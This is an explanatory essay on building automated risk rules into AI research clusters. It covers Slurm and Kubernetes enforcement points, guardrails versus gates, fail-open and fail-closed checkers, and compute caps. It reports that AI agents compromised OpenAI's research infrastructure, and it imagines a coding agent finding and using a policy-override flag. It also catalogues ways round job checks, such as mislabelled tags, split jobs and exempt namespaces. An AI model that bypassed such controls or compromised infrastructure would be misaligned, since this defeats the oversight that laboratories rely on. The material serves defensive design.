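# Automated risk rules in AI research clusters: what job schedulers and experiment tooling can enforce

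## What does it mean to build risk rules into research tooling?

AI laboratories do their research on clusters, which are large groups of computers that many people share. A job is a unit of work that someone submits to a cluster, such as a training run, an evaluation or a data-processing task. Software already checks whether a job request makes sense, whether the project has budget left and whether enough processors are free. Building risk rules into research tooling means adding checks for danger, which the software applies to every job, including the many that no person reviews. A rule might limit how much processing a job can use, require a label stating which model it runs, stop certain jobs until a person approves them, or switch on logging by default.

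### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher thinks a different way of scoring answers would make a model better at fixing bugs in code. To find out, she has to train a copy of the model with the new scoring and compare it with a copy trained the old way.

The researcher starts with a configuration file, a short text file that specifies which stored model to begin from, which programming problems to use, how many training steps to take and how many GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic of training) to request. Often this is a colleague's file with a few lines changed. A program called a launcher reads the file, bundles it with the right version of the laboratory's code and sends a request to the scheduler, which decides when and on which machines each job runs. Slurm, common on academic supercomputers, is one scheduler, and Kubernetes with a queueing add-on does the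 same work. If she asks for 64 GPUs for two days, the job can use up to 3,072 GPU-hours, and it waits in a queue until 64 GPUs are free.

Her experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and changes slightly so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This requires thousands of attempts. For each one, the job sends a problem to an inference engine, the service that runs a model and returns its output. If the model works as an agent, its output includes commands, which the job runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the model can open files and run tests. At this stage the experiment can reach something outside itself, and OpenAI can cut the job off. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this.

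While the job runs, a tracker collects its scores, errors and settings and plots curves for the researcher to watch. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, which is one or more files containing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To get her result, the researcher evaluates the last checkpoint in a separate job. The checkpoint stays in storage, and someone else can later name it in a configuration file as a starting point. A model's lineage is the record of the checkpoints, datasets and jobs it came from. The launchers, configuration files, trackers and checkpoint stores make up the experiment tooling.

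No step on this path requires a person to act. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company account of how its researchers use coding agents, reports that agents took on notably more of some kinds of work, including monitoring runs, between January and August 2026.

### Harm before release

Research risk is harm that can arise along this path before anyone releases a model. Training may create a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, whether or not the researcher intended it. An agent may act outside its test environment. Weights may leak, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without monitoring. A researcher may also find an unsafe method, such as a way to remove a model's refusals with few resources. A method that fits on one page is harder to secure than a checkpoint.

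Two of these became real concerns at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and neither depended on customers using a model. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. On August 7, the company confined Astra, a model it had not yet released, to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities.

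Another worry is the pace of research itself. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats highly automated AI research as a possible source of extreme risk in scenarios where progress accelerates dramatically. The experts at the workshop disagreed about how likely such scenarios are. A rule that inspects jobs one at a time can do little about this kind of risk, since each job in an accelerating programme may be harmless on its own.

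Product risk is harm that comes through a released model, such as bad medical advice or help with a crime. Laboratories manage it with release reviews, terms of use and filters on what the public can ask, but most of these controls take effect too late to cover a research job. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follow this division by stage, with sandboxing for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. The definition of research risk above includes internal deployment, in which employees use a model that outsiders cannot reach, because the agents that write and launch experiments are internally deployed models.

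### Rules as code

Policy-as-code means rules in a machine-readable form, which an organisation keeps under version control (so that each change has an author and a date), tests like other software and applies automatically. Take a sentence from an imaginary staff handbook: "Ask the safety team before you run a model without its safeguards on a machine with internet access." It works only if the researcher has read the handbook and remembers it. As code, the rule might look like this:

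```
if job.safeguards == "off" and job.internet_access == true:
    hold(job, approver = "safety-team")
```

Whoever writes the rule can test it with made-up jobs. The code should stop a job with safeguards off and internet access on, and run one with safeguards on. But the code covers fewer cases than the sentence in the handbook. A careful reader of the handbook would probably ask before running a model with half its safeguards off, while the code lets that job run. The code also depends on a person or program having set the value of `safeguards` correctly.

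When a job meets the condition in a rule, the system can do five things to it.

| Action | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The system refuses the job; the researcher must change it and submit again | The request exceeds the project's compute cap |
| Hold | The job may not start, or may not continue, until someone or something releases it | A model without safeguards would have internet access |
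| Warn | The job runs and the researcher sees a message | The job is close to its project's cap |
| Modify | The system changes the job, then lets it run | The system switches on logging that the researcher left off |
| Record | The job runs unchanged and the system keeps an entry | The entry links the new checkpoint to its parent |

A gate is a point where work stops until a person approves it, so a hold that waits for a person is a gate. A guardrail is an automated limit or default that lets work proceed unless it crosses a stated line. Warnings, modifications and records are guardrails on this definition. So is a denial, which sounds odd given that it stops the job, but nobody has to review anything: the researcher can see the line and bring the job back inside it without asking. (In talk about chatbots, "guardrail" usually means a filter on what the model writes. That is a different thing.)

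### More work than people can read

The main argument for automatic rules is that there are too many experiments for people to review. A committee could read the plans if a laboratory ran ten experiments a week. The figures from 2026 are much higher, although the laboratories measured the most striking ones themselves.

OpenAI reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Fortune (2026) also reported the 3.1 figure, but attributed it to OpenAI rather than measuring it independently.

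OpenAI cautions that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that its supply of compute grew over the same period. The same data also show that people are still involved, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours included at least one intervention. But a researcher who steps in to get a stuck agent moving is pursuing the result and may not be thinking about risk.

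Anthropic's self-reported numbers support the same conclusion. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that the company counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August; *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) puts the number at over 30,000. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

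These figures show how much activity there is to oversee, but they don't count jobs. One agent may submit a hundred jobs in a day or spend the day editing a document, so the length of any scheduler's queue remains unknown. The little outside evidence available concerns the speed of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal Anthropic data and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

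The best-documented account of how this sort of pressure affects review comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, during which the company set out to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, the bundles of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to check before they join the main code. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

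The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without comment held steady at around half. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The Decoder reports a broadly similar limit on human review at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck.

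The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a rough sign of mistakes that got through, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure can miss defects and incidents. I would not take much reassurance from it about research risk, because a leak of weights, unlike a bad code change, can't be reversed.

The argument from volume is also weaker than its advocates sometimes suggest. People cannot read everything, but it doesn't follow that fixed rules should replace human review. The company in the study chose AI reviewers, which exercise something like judgment and make their own kinds of error. A laboratory could also run fewer experiments.

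### Guardrails instead of gates

Software security teams faced a similar problem more than a decade earlier. In 2009 Jason Chan took charge of security at VMware, whose online services received new code once a month. Each release involved 12 to 18 hours of downtime, 50 to 60 people in a room and a document of more than 100 pages. In 2011 he moved to Netflix, where engineers were already releasing new code dozens of times a day, too often for reviews designed around monthly releases.

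Chan introduced the principle of "guardrails, not gates" at the security conference LASCON in 2013. *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, his essay that grew out of a 2024 keynote, explains it with a comparison from traffic control. At a toll booth, every car stops while somebody decides whether it may go on, whereas a guardrail runs along the edge of the road and traffic keeps moving. Design reviews and penetration tests (hired attacks on one's own system) are toll booths when a team has to wait for their outcome. The alternative is to monitor continuously whether teams use the recommended patterns, without stopping their work.

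Chan argues that gates interrupt engineers who need long stretches of concentration and slow the feedback they learn from. He also argues that a central security team cannot depend on meeting with engineers one at a time, because it has to grow more slowly than the company it serves. This staffing problem also applies to AI laboratories, where it is worse because agents multiply the work without adding staff. Chan bases his argument on long experience and offers no controlled comparison.

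Chan gave an example of a guardrail in a podcast interview while still at Netflix, The Secure Developer's *Ep. #28, Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*. His team built Repokid, a tool for managing permissions in Amazon's cloud. A new application received a standard set of permissions. Repokid tracked which ones the application used, notified the developers, and removed the rest. In the table's terms, it recorded, warned and modified. Chan said developers rarely needed a removal undone, though he gave no number.

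He also compared the approach to self-service checkout in a grocery store. Most shoppers scan their goods and leave, but anyone buying alcohol or cigarettes has to talk to a person. The approach therefore keeps gates, but only for a minimum set of things that could do real damage, and it depends on being able to list those things beforehand. A shop can do this because its list of restricted goods is short and hardly changes, and the barcode on a bottle of whisky correctly identifies it.

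Netflix was in nearly as good a position, because its standard permissions came from years of watching hundreds or thousands of applications, and a developer who lost a permission by mistake could ask for it back. A laboratory training a new kind of model has no such history, and some of its mistakes can't be undone. Chan's "paved road", the set of well-supported tools that central teams offer, was also optional, and engineers who left it took responsibility for the consequences. That arrangement doesn't transfer either. A rule against running an unsafeguarded model on the open internet can hardly be optional, and it is unclear what taking responsibility would mean for an agent that submits a job overnight.

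But the list is the hardest thing to carry over. Some dangerous properties are visible when a researcher submits a job, such as its size, the model it uses and whether it has internet access, but researchers run the experiment to find out about others. A rule restricting models with critical cyber capabilities could not have been applied to Astra until preliminary evidence appeared in August. A broader rule that treated every new frontier model as dangerous until tests indicated otherwise would have covered Astra from its first training run. It would also have delayed a lot of harmless work, which Chan was trying to avoid.

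## Where between the configuration file and the GPU can a rule be enforced?

Software can check a job in at least six places, from the launcher to the inference engine. Software that can read more of the experiment tends to be software the researcher controls. For example, she can edit the launcher, which has the whole configuration file, but not the scheduler, which receives little more than a request for machines and a few labels.

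### A 64-GPU job and a rule for it

Suppose the researcher from the bug-fixing experiment now wants to fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further, to make it better at using command-line tools. She requests 64 GPUs for two days. During training, the model works as an agent and runs commands in sandboxes with open outbound network access, because it needs to download software packages. She has also switched off the safety classifiers, which screen the model's input and output for dangerous content, because they interrupt some attempts and distort the scores. Each choice has an ordinary reason, but together they give an unscreened agent internet access for two days.

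A laboratory might write this rule:

```
if job.gpus >= 8:
    if missing(job.tools) or missing(job.classifiers):
        deny("Add the 'tools' and 'classifiers' tags and submit again.")
    elif job.tools == "on" and job.classifiers == "off" and job.outbound_network == "open":
        hold(job, approver = "safety-team")
```

The researcher declares `tools` and `classifiers`. The system should measure `gpus` and `outbound_network` for itself, though not every enforcement point can. The threshold of eight GPUs is arbitrary and, as with compute caps, the researcher could get under it by splitting the job into smaller ones.

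She might submit the job without tags, tag it correctly, or mislabel it with `classifiers = "on"`, perhaps because she copied a colleague's file. The rule should deny the untagged job and hold the correctly tagged one. The mislabelled job satisfies the rule as written, so only a check of whether the classifiers are actually on can stop it.

| Enforcement point | What it can read | What it can do | Can the submitter get round it? |
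|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher or preflight check | The whole configuration file | Warn, refuse, fill in tags | Yes, easily |
| Command-line filter | Every submission option and the user's settings | Refuse, change, log | Yes, with some knowledge |
| Scheduler submission hook | Requested machines, tags, user, start-up script | Refuse, change, hold | Not if it covers later edits too |
| Start-of-job script | Tags, assigned GPUs, the machine itself | Send the job back to the queue | Not if administrators own and run it |
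| Network and storage permissions | Who is asking for which connection or file | Block | No, unless she can change permissions |
| Inference engine | Each request for model output | Refuse output | Only by running the model somewhere else |

### Advice from the launcher

A preflight check is code that examines a job before the launcher sends it. SpikeLab, a library at the University of California, Santa Cruz for analysing recordings of neurons, has one for the jobs it submits to a Kubernetes cluster. Its policy module reports findings at three levels: PASS, WARN and BLOCK. It warns if a job requests more GPUs than the guidance for interactive work, would run longer than a configured maximum, or requests processors and memory that differ from its limits. The only check that can block is for jobs that reserve machines and then do nothing, such as those containing the command `sleep infinity`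 or a sleep of 24 hours or more.

In a code comment, the developers describe this check as a "best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary" and note that an endless loop of one-minute sleeps gets past it. They wanted to flag accidents and did not try to stop determined users. They also let a blocked user override the check by resubmitting with `allow_policy_risk=True`, as SpikeLab's user guide, *Batch Jobs*, explains. The thresholds are set in a profile file, and users can load their own profiles.

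BLOCK is therefore only advisory. A check is binding only if the person submitting the job cannot bypass it, however severe its message. The technical reference for SpikeLab warns that the function that summarizes the findings returns PASS for an empty list, so a check that never ran gives the same result as a job with no faults. Proving later that the checks ran requires a separate record of each one.

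An advisory check would still help with the 64-GPU job. The launcher can read the configuration file and copy the classifier setting into the job's tags, so the researcher doesn't carry over an old label by mistake. It can also show a warning, before she leaves for the evening, that open network access will mean waiting for approval. But she can skip the launcher and send the scheduler a request she wrote herself. Coding agents could make this more common, because an agent told to get a job running might find the override in the documentation and use it, as it would fix any other error.

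### Slurm's filter and Slurm's hook

Slurm users normally submit work with one of three commands. `sbatch` queues a script to run later, `salloc` reserves machines for interactive use, and `srun` starts a program directly. Slurm's cli_filter plugin runs inside these commands, on the machine where the user types them. According to the *cli_filter Plugin API* documentation from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the plugin can set default options before the command reads the user's own, change or refuse the request before the command contacts the scheduler, and log the job once it has a number. The plugin can read all the options and the environment, which is the set of named values that the user's session passes to the programs it starts.

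The filter came from NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre that found central checks too restrictive. In *cli_filter*, a talk about the filter's design, Jacobsen (2017) explained that NERSC had to keep slow checks out of the central controller, and that processing requests it was going to reject added to a busy controller's load. One of his examples queries the shared file system to see whether the user has exceeded a storage quota. If the file system hangs, a check on the user's side delays one person, while the same check on the controller could delay everybody.

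Jacobsen and SchedMD both warn against relying on the filter for security. Slurm's commands read their settings from a file called `slurm.conf`, and a user can point them to a copy that turns the filter off. A user can also build a private version of the commands without the filter, according to comments in SchedMD's sample filter script. Users can even bypass the filter by accident, because it runs only inside Slurm's commands, so a program that submits jobs through `slurmrestd`, Slurm's web interface, never triggers it.

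The job_submit plugin closes these routes because it runs inside `slurmctld`, the central controller. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* specifies that the controller calls the plugin whichever command the user chose, including `slurmrestd`. Most sites would write the rule as a script in Lua, a small programming language. The script receives the request before Slurm fills in the defaults, so it can detect when the user has left a required tag empty. It also receives the user's identity and the partitions, or named groups of machines, the user may use.

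The script can reject the job with a message or rewrite parts of it and let it through. Slurm holds any job with priority zero, so the script can hold the 64-GPU job by setting its priority to zero. Outside academic centres, CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, describes the same kind of script in its documentation as a way to require fields, limit resources and redirect jobs to particular queues.

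The disadvantage is that the script has to be fast. The controller holds internal locks while the script runs, so only one copy can run at a time and most of the controller's other work waits. If the script took a fifth of a second, the controller could accept at most five jobs a second, and an agent that submitted 1,000 small jobs would keep it busy for more than three minutes. Comparing a few fields takes far less time than that, but looking up an approval in a remote database might take that long or longer, and a slow database would slow the whole cluster.

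The other limitation is that only `sbatch` sends the job's environment to the controller. If the laboratory keeps its tags in an environment variable called `RISK_TAGS`, the script can't find them for jobs submitted through `salloc` or `srun`, even if the researcher set the variable correctly. The rule must then either reject every interactive job with eight or more GPUs or let anyone bypass it by using `srun`.

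Tags are safer in a field that belongs to the job itself, such as the free-text comment. The command-line filter can copy them there for the user's convenience, and the submission hook can require them. Jacobsen showed how NERSC kept the filter and hook consistent by making each a script of a few lines that called the same shared code.

Even determining whether a job requests 64 GPUs takes some work. SchedMD's sample submission script lists four fields in which a GPU request can appear, for GPUs per node, per task, per socket or per job. The researcher could request 64 GPUs for the whole job, or eight on each of eight machines. A script that reads only the whole-job field finds no GPUs in the second request and doesn't apply the rule.

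She can also edit a job after submitting it, and Slurm checks edits with a separate function, `slurm_job_modify`. If a laboratory leaves the rule out of this function, she could submit an acceptable job and then break the rule by editing it while it waits. The function must also look up the fields that the edit doesn't change. Otherwise an edit that only shortens the time limit would appear to have no tags, and the rule would deny it. Jacobsen's example code avoids this by reading the stored job before applying the requested changes.

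SchedMD's sample also exempts root, the administrator account with unlimited permissions. This is sensible for repairs, but if the laboratory's launcher submitted everyone's jobs as root, a copied rule would not apply to any of them.

With these details right, the hook denies the untagged job and holds the correctly labelled one. If the laboratory keeps machines with internet access in their own partition, the hook can also work out the network condition without asking the researcher. But it accepts the mislabelled job. The hook can read the start-up script, but that script usually just starts a training program and names the configuration file that contains the classifier setting.

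### On the machine, before training starts

Once Slurm has assigned machines to a job, it can run scripts before the job's own program begins. The important difference between them for enforcement is whose account they run under. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists some that run with the user's own permissions, including one that the user can supply on the command line. Researchers don't control Prolog, which normally runs as root on each machine, or PrologSlurmctld, which runs on the same machine as the controller.

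Prolog can read the job's comment, its owner and the GPUs that Slurm assigned to it. Since it runs on the machine itself, it can also take measurements. For example, it could try to connect to an outside address to check whether the network is open, instead of relying on a tag or partition name. By default, Slurm runs Prolog on a machine only when the first part of the job starts there, but a configuration setting makes it run earlier, when Slurm allocates the machines.

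Prolog is a poor place to refuse a job. If it fails, Slurm treats the machine as faulty and drains it, so the machine gets no more work until an administrator returns it to service. Slurm also sends the job back to the queue, on hold by default. On a cluster with eight GPUs per machine, refusing the 64-GPU job through Prolog would take eight healthy machines out of service. A failure in PrologSlurmctld, the script that runs on the controller, sends the job back without draining any machines. It would therefore make more sense for Prolog to measure and report, and for the controller's script to refuse jobs.

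None of this catches the mislabelled job. Prolog would detect that the network is open, but the rule allows that as long as the classifiers are on. Prolog runs before the training program starts, so it can't detect that they are off.

### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes checks every request to create, change or delete something in the cluster at a central API server. The server first establishes who sent the request and whether they have permission. It then runs admission control, which has a mutating stage that can change the request and a validating stage that can only accept or reject it.

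Mutating webhooks (web services that the API server calls for a decision) run one after another in no fixed order, so a later one can undo an earlier one's changes. The validating stage starts only after they have all finished. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* therefore recommends checking the final result at that stage, even for values that a mutating webhook set. For the 64-GPU job, a mutating rule might turn on logging, and a validating rule would confirm that logging was still on and that both tags were present.

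A laboratory can build the rule in two ways. It can run a webhook, usually with a policy engine so that nobody has to program the service from scratch. The reference notes *Admission Controllers* list OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno as examples of such engines. It can also write the rule in CEL, the Common Expression Language, which the API server evaluates itself. Kubernetes recommends CEL when possible because it needs no extra server. CEL can check for a required tag, but a rule that consults an outside system, such as a list of approvals, needs a webhook.

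Research clusters already enforce rules about required fields, though for mundane reasons. EIDF, a research computing service in Edinburgh, makes users of its GPU cluster fill in a field that generates a name for each job, and enforces this automatically. Without it, two jobs could have the same name and support staff would have trouble telling them apart.

Admission control has no "hold" response, but a mutating rule can set a Kubernetes job's `suspend` field so that the cluster stores the job without starting it. The researcher may have permission to edit her own job, so a validating rule has to stop her from changing the field back. A rule based on job size also has to examine the job as a whole. Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, and the 64-GPU job may consist of eight pods with eight GPUs each, so a 32-GPU threshold applied to each pod would miss it.

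Submitters cannot skip the API server, but some may be able to use an exemption. Administrators usually exempt some namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) so that a faulty rule cannot block the cluster's own components, and anyone who can create jobs in an exempt namespace escapes the rule. A policy engine also can't stop someone from disabling it. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* notes that Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configuration through admission webhooks, so the laboratory has to use ordinary permissions to restrict who can make those changes.

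Much as in Slurm, the API server rejects the example job if it has no tag, suspends it if the tag is correct and admits it if the tag is wrong. The API server receives more information about the job than Slurm's controller does, including container images, commands and labels, but the classifier setting may still be in a file that the training program opens later.

### Permissions and the inference engine

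All the checks so far happen before the job does any work, and most of them depend on what somebody wrote about it. Network and storage permissions apply throughout the job's two-day run. A firewall allows or blocks each connection, and a storage service does the same for each file. These checks can't take the experiment's purpose into account, but a wrong label doesn't affect them either. OpenAI's research supercomputers combine these permissions with the previous layer. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes a Kubernetes system with admission policies, role-based permissions and a segregated network.

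Permissions can make part of the worked rule much more reliable. Suppose the firewall blocks outbound connections for every job unless the system opens them for a particular one. If a researcher declares that her job needs network access, the system holds the job until it is approved, then opens the network for it. If she declares that it needs none, it gets none, so she gains nothing by lying. Storage permissions can protect the model in a similar way. If her project isn't allowed to read a restricted checkpoint, she can't fine-tune it, whichever command she uses. Blocking the network is inconvenient, though, because her agent still needs its software packages, and the laboratory would have to keep internal copies or approve specific outside addresses.

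The inference engine is the first layer that can detect the false classifier tag. If the engine, rather than the researcher's code, runs the classifiers, the system has its own record of whether they are on and can compare it with the tag, provided somebody has built that check. The 64-GPU job would then show `classifiers = "on"` in its tags but no classifier running, and the engine could reject its requests.

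OpenAI put its own mechanism for stopping jobs at this layer. The company's reason, as reported in Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), is that research code is decentralised and changes often, while inference passes through a small number of uniform code paths. According to ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026), a stopped job's code keeps running and can keep requesting output it no longer receives. The scheduler would still have to cancel the job to free its 64 GPUs.

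Some jobs bypass rules enforced in the inference engine. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of written examples changes the model without generating any output from it. A researcher could also load the weights onto her own 64 GPUs and generate output there. Only a storage permission on the weights would prevent that, which is a good reason to enforce rules in both the engine and the storage system.

### When the checker itself breaks

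A check can fail to run because its server crashes or its script contains a typo. When that happens, a fail-open system lets work proceed and a fail-closed system stops it. Kubernetes lets administrators choose between the two with the `failurePolicy` setting, where `Fail` rejects any request that the webhook could not check and `Ignore` admits it.

Kubernetes defaults to `Fail`, but Gatekeeper 3.17 defaults to `Ignore` and relies on a later audit to find whatever got in during an outage. Styra's *Fail Open Mitigation* likewise recommends failing open for validating webhooks that cover every kind of resource, and using monitoring to find what they missed. Kubernetes suggests failing open for mutating webhooks and leaving enforcement to the validating stage.

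This advice is meant to prevent a cluster from blocking its own recovery. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* recounts an outage in which a fail-closed webhook went down and the cluster then rejected the requests needed to restart it. Gatekeeper's documentation describes a more extreme case. If someone deletes every machine in the cluster, the policy engine goes down too, and the cluster cannot add a new machine because the engine isn't there to approve it. To recover, someone has to delete the webhook's configuration by hand, which switches the rule off. A laboratory should decide in advance who may do this.

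Portal's *Fail-closed semantics*, the documentation of a smaller policy tool, argues the opposite, that checkers should fail closed. If a broken checker fails open, it stops enforcing the rules while people go on believing they are in force. A checker that fails closed disrupts everybody's work, so the operator hears about it within minutes instead of months. The point is fair, but it assumes that the operator will repair the checker rather than turn it off to end the complaints.

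Whether a rule should fail open or closed depends largely on whether a later audit can undo the harm. If a web service is admitted without a required label, somebody can add the label the next day. If the 64-GPU job is admitted during a ten-minute outage and an audit finds it an hour later, the agent has already had an hour of open network access without classifiers, and ending the job cannot retrieve anything it sent out. Failing closed therefore looks better for this rule, provided the rule is narrow. Kubernetes lets administrators limit which requests a webhook applies to, so an outage might delay new GPU jobs without preventing the cluster from repairing itself, although Gatekeeper's documentation warns that it is hard to be sure every critical component is exempt. A CEL rule avoids most of this problem because it does not depend on a separate server that could fail.

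Slurm, by contrast, goes back to the last working version of the submission script if somebody breaks it while the controller is running. The cluster keeps running under the old rules, so a team that has just added the hold for unscreened agents may wrongly think the hold is active. If the script is invalid when the controller restarts, the controller does not start, and no new jobs run.

A start-of-job Prolog script can fail over something even smaller, such as a missing execute permission. *Prolog Script Updates Are Not Taking Effect*, a support page from the GPU cloud company Crusoe, describes how jobs then fail, machines drain, and an administrator has to correct the file and return the machines to service by hand. If this happened to eight machines with eight GPUs each and nobody noticed for 12 hours, 768 GPU-hours would go to waste, a quarter of what the researcher's whole experiment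 needs.

Failing closed is most disruptive at the inference engine, because it affects jobs that are already running. A broken admission check delays new work, but Raj reports that OpenAI's system denies all inference requests if the central service becomes unavailable, so every experiment that relies on that system for model output would stall at once. The burden of this caution is hard to estimate. OpenAI says that raising the security standards of its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure, and the statement covers far more than broken checkers.

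## What can a compute cap limit?

A compute cap limits how much processing a job, a project or a model may use. It is easier to enforce than a rule about safety classifiers because the scheduler assigns the GPUs and times each job itself, so mislabeling a job doesn't affect enforcement. However, the amount of processing is only a rough guide to how dangerous an experiment is. Caps suit large training runs but do very little about small jobs, some of which are also risky.

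### Two ways to estimate training compute

Schedulers count GPU-hours, while laws count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations of training. A laboratory that wants its caps to line up with the law has to convert one into the other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, give two formulas. One starts from the model:

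C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, shows where the six comes from. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four more, for a total of six.

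A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap on model size could block the first model and allow the second, even though the second took more compute.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

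C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one GPU in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. One model in the annex used 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The parameter formula overestimates compute for sparse models if it counts all their parameters, because these models use only some of them for each token. Epoch advises counting only the active ones. For a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, using the full count would give an estimate ten times too high.

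The formula also goes wrong for reinforcement learning with heavy sampling, where a job may learn from only a few of its attempts. In the similar case of private synthetic data, the European Commission includes discarded samples: if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for generating all 100 counts. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 × P operations. If each sample contains T tokens, generating all 100 takes 200 × P × T operations and training on ten takes 60 × P × T, for a total of 260 × P × T. The formula gives 60 × P × T if D covers only the ten samples, less than a quarter of the total, and 600 × P × T if D covers all 100, more than twice the total.

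The hardware formula works for sampling, because it counts GPU time whatever the GPUs are doing, but it needs a realistic utilisation figure. GPUs often run far slower when generating text than in ordinary training, and in agent training they may also wait for a sandbox to finish a test. The utilisation that common monitoring tools report doesn't help much, because it is usually the share of time that a GPU is busy at all. It can be close to 100% for a job that runs at a small fraction of peak speed.

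Low precision causes a different error. Many recent GPUs run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. Entering the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit job therefore gives about half the correct count. Some jobs also repeat calculations to save memory. Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out an industry body's counting rules, exclude these repeats, but the GPUs still spend time on them.

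The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30%. A scheduler's estimate can be even rougher when it is only used to decide whether a job may start. If the scheduler assumes 100% utilisation at the fastest precision the GPU supports, the job cannot exceed the estimate, which may be several times too high.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Take a GPU with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the H100's, and a utilisation of 40%. It performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate:

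| Work | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10^17 | 0.33 (20 minutes) |
| Run the example job on 64 GPUs for two days | 4.4 × 10^21 | 3,072 |
| Reach the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 69,000 |
| Reach the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 6.9 million |
| Reach the threshold in California and New York | 10^26 | 69 million |

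Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 GPUs about 29 days. It is roughly 21 million times as much compute as the small fine-tuning job.

Suppose a laboratory holds every job above 100,000 GPU-hours for approval. The cap would catch a frontier training run submitted as one job, but the 64-GPU job would have to be more than thirty times larger to need approval. To catch the small fine-tuning job, the laboratory would have to set the cap below 20 GPU-minutes, which would also hold almost every experiment on the cluster and many debugging jobs.

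This matters because small jobs can add a lot of capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility study of AI hardware controls, puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute for pre-training, the large initial run that gives a model its general abilities. But Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

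A cap in GPU-hours also loosens when the laboratory buys faster machines. At equal utilisation, an H100 does about three times as much computation per hour as Nvidia's older A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. If the laboratory upgrades from A100s to H100s without lowering the cap, the amount of computation allowed roughly triples, even though nobody decided to raise the limit.

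### Limits in the scheduler

Clusters have capped jobs for years to share machines fairly. The University of Copenhagen's *Update to CPU limits on Mjolnir cluster (action may be required)* limits each job to 48 processors. A larger job never starts. Slurm leaves it in the queue with the reason `QOSMaxCpuPerJobLimit`, and the user has to cancel it and submit a smaller one. A researcher would probably work this out, but a badly written agent could wait indefinitely.

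Other limits apply to time or to the number of jobs running at once. UCGD's *Quality of Service and Job Limits*, the rules for a genetics cluster in Utah, allows 21 jobs per user and 28 per group in its queue for long jobs. Its low-priority queue has no such cap, but jobs there can run for at most eight hours and give way to clinical work. University of Florida Research Computing's *partition limits* gives GPU jobs up to 14 days. The centre doubled this from seven after looking at how people used its GPUs, and said it would lower the limit again if demand grew. Adjusting a limit to demand is sensible for a shared machine, but a risk cap would need a different reason for changing, because low demand doesn't make an experiment safer.

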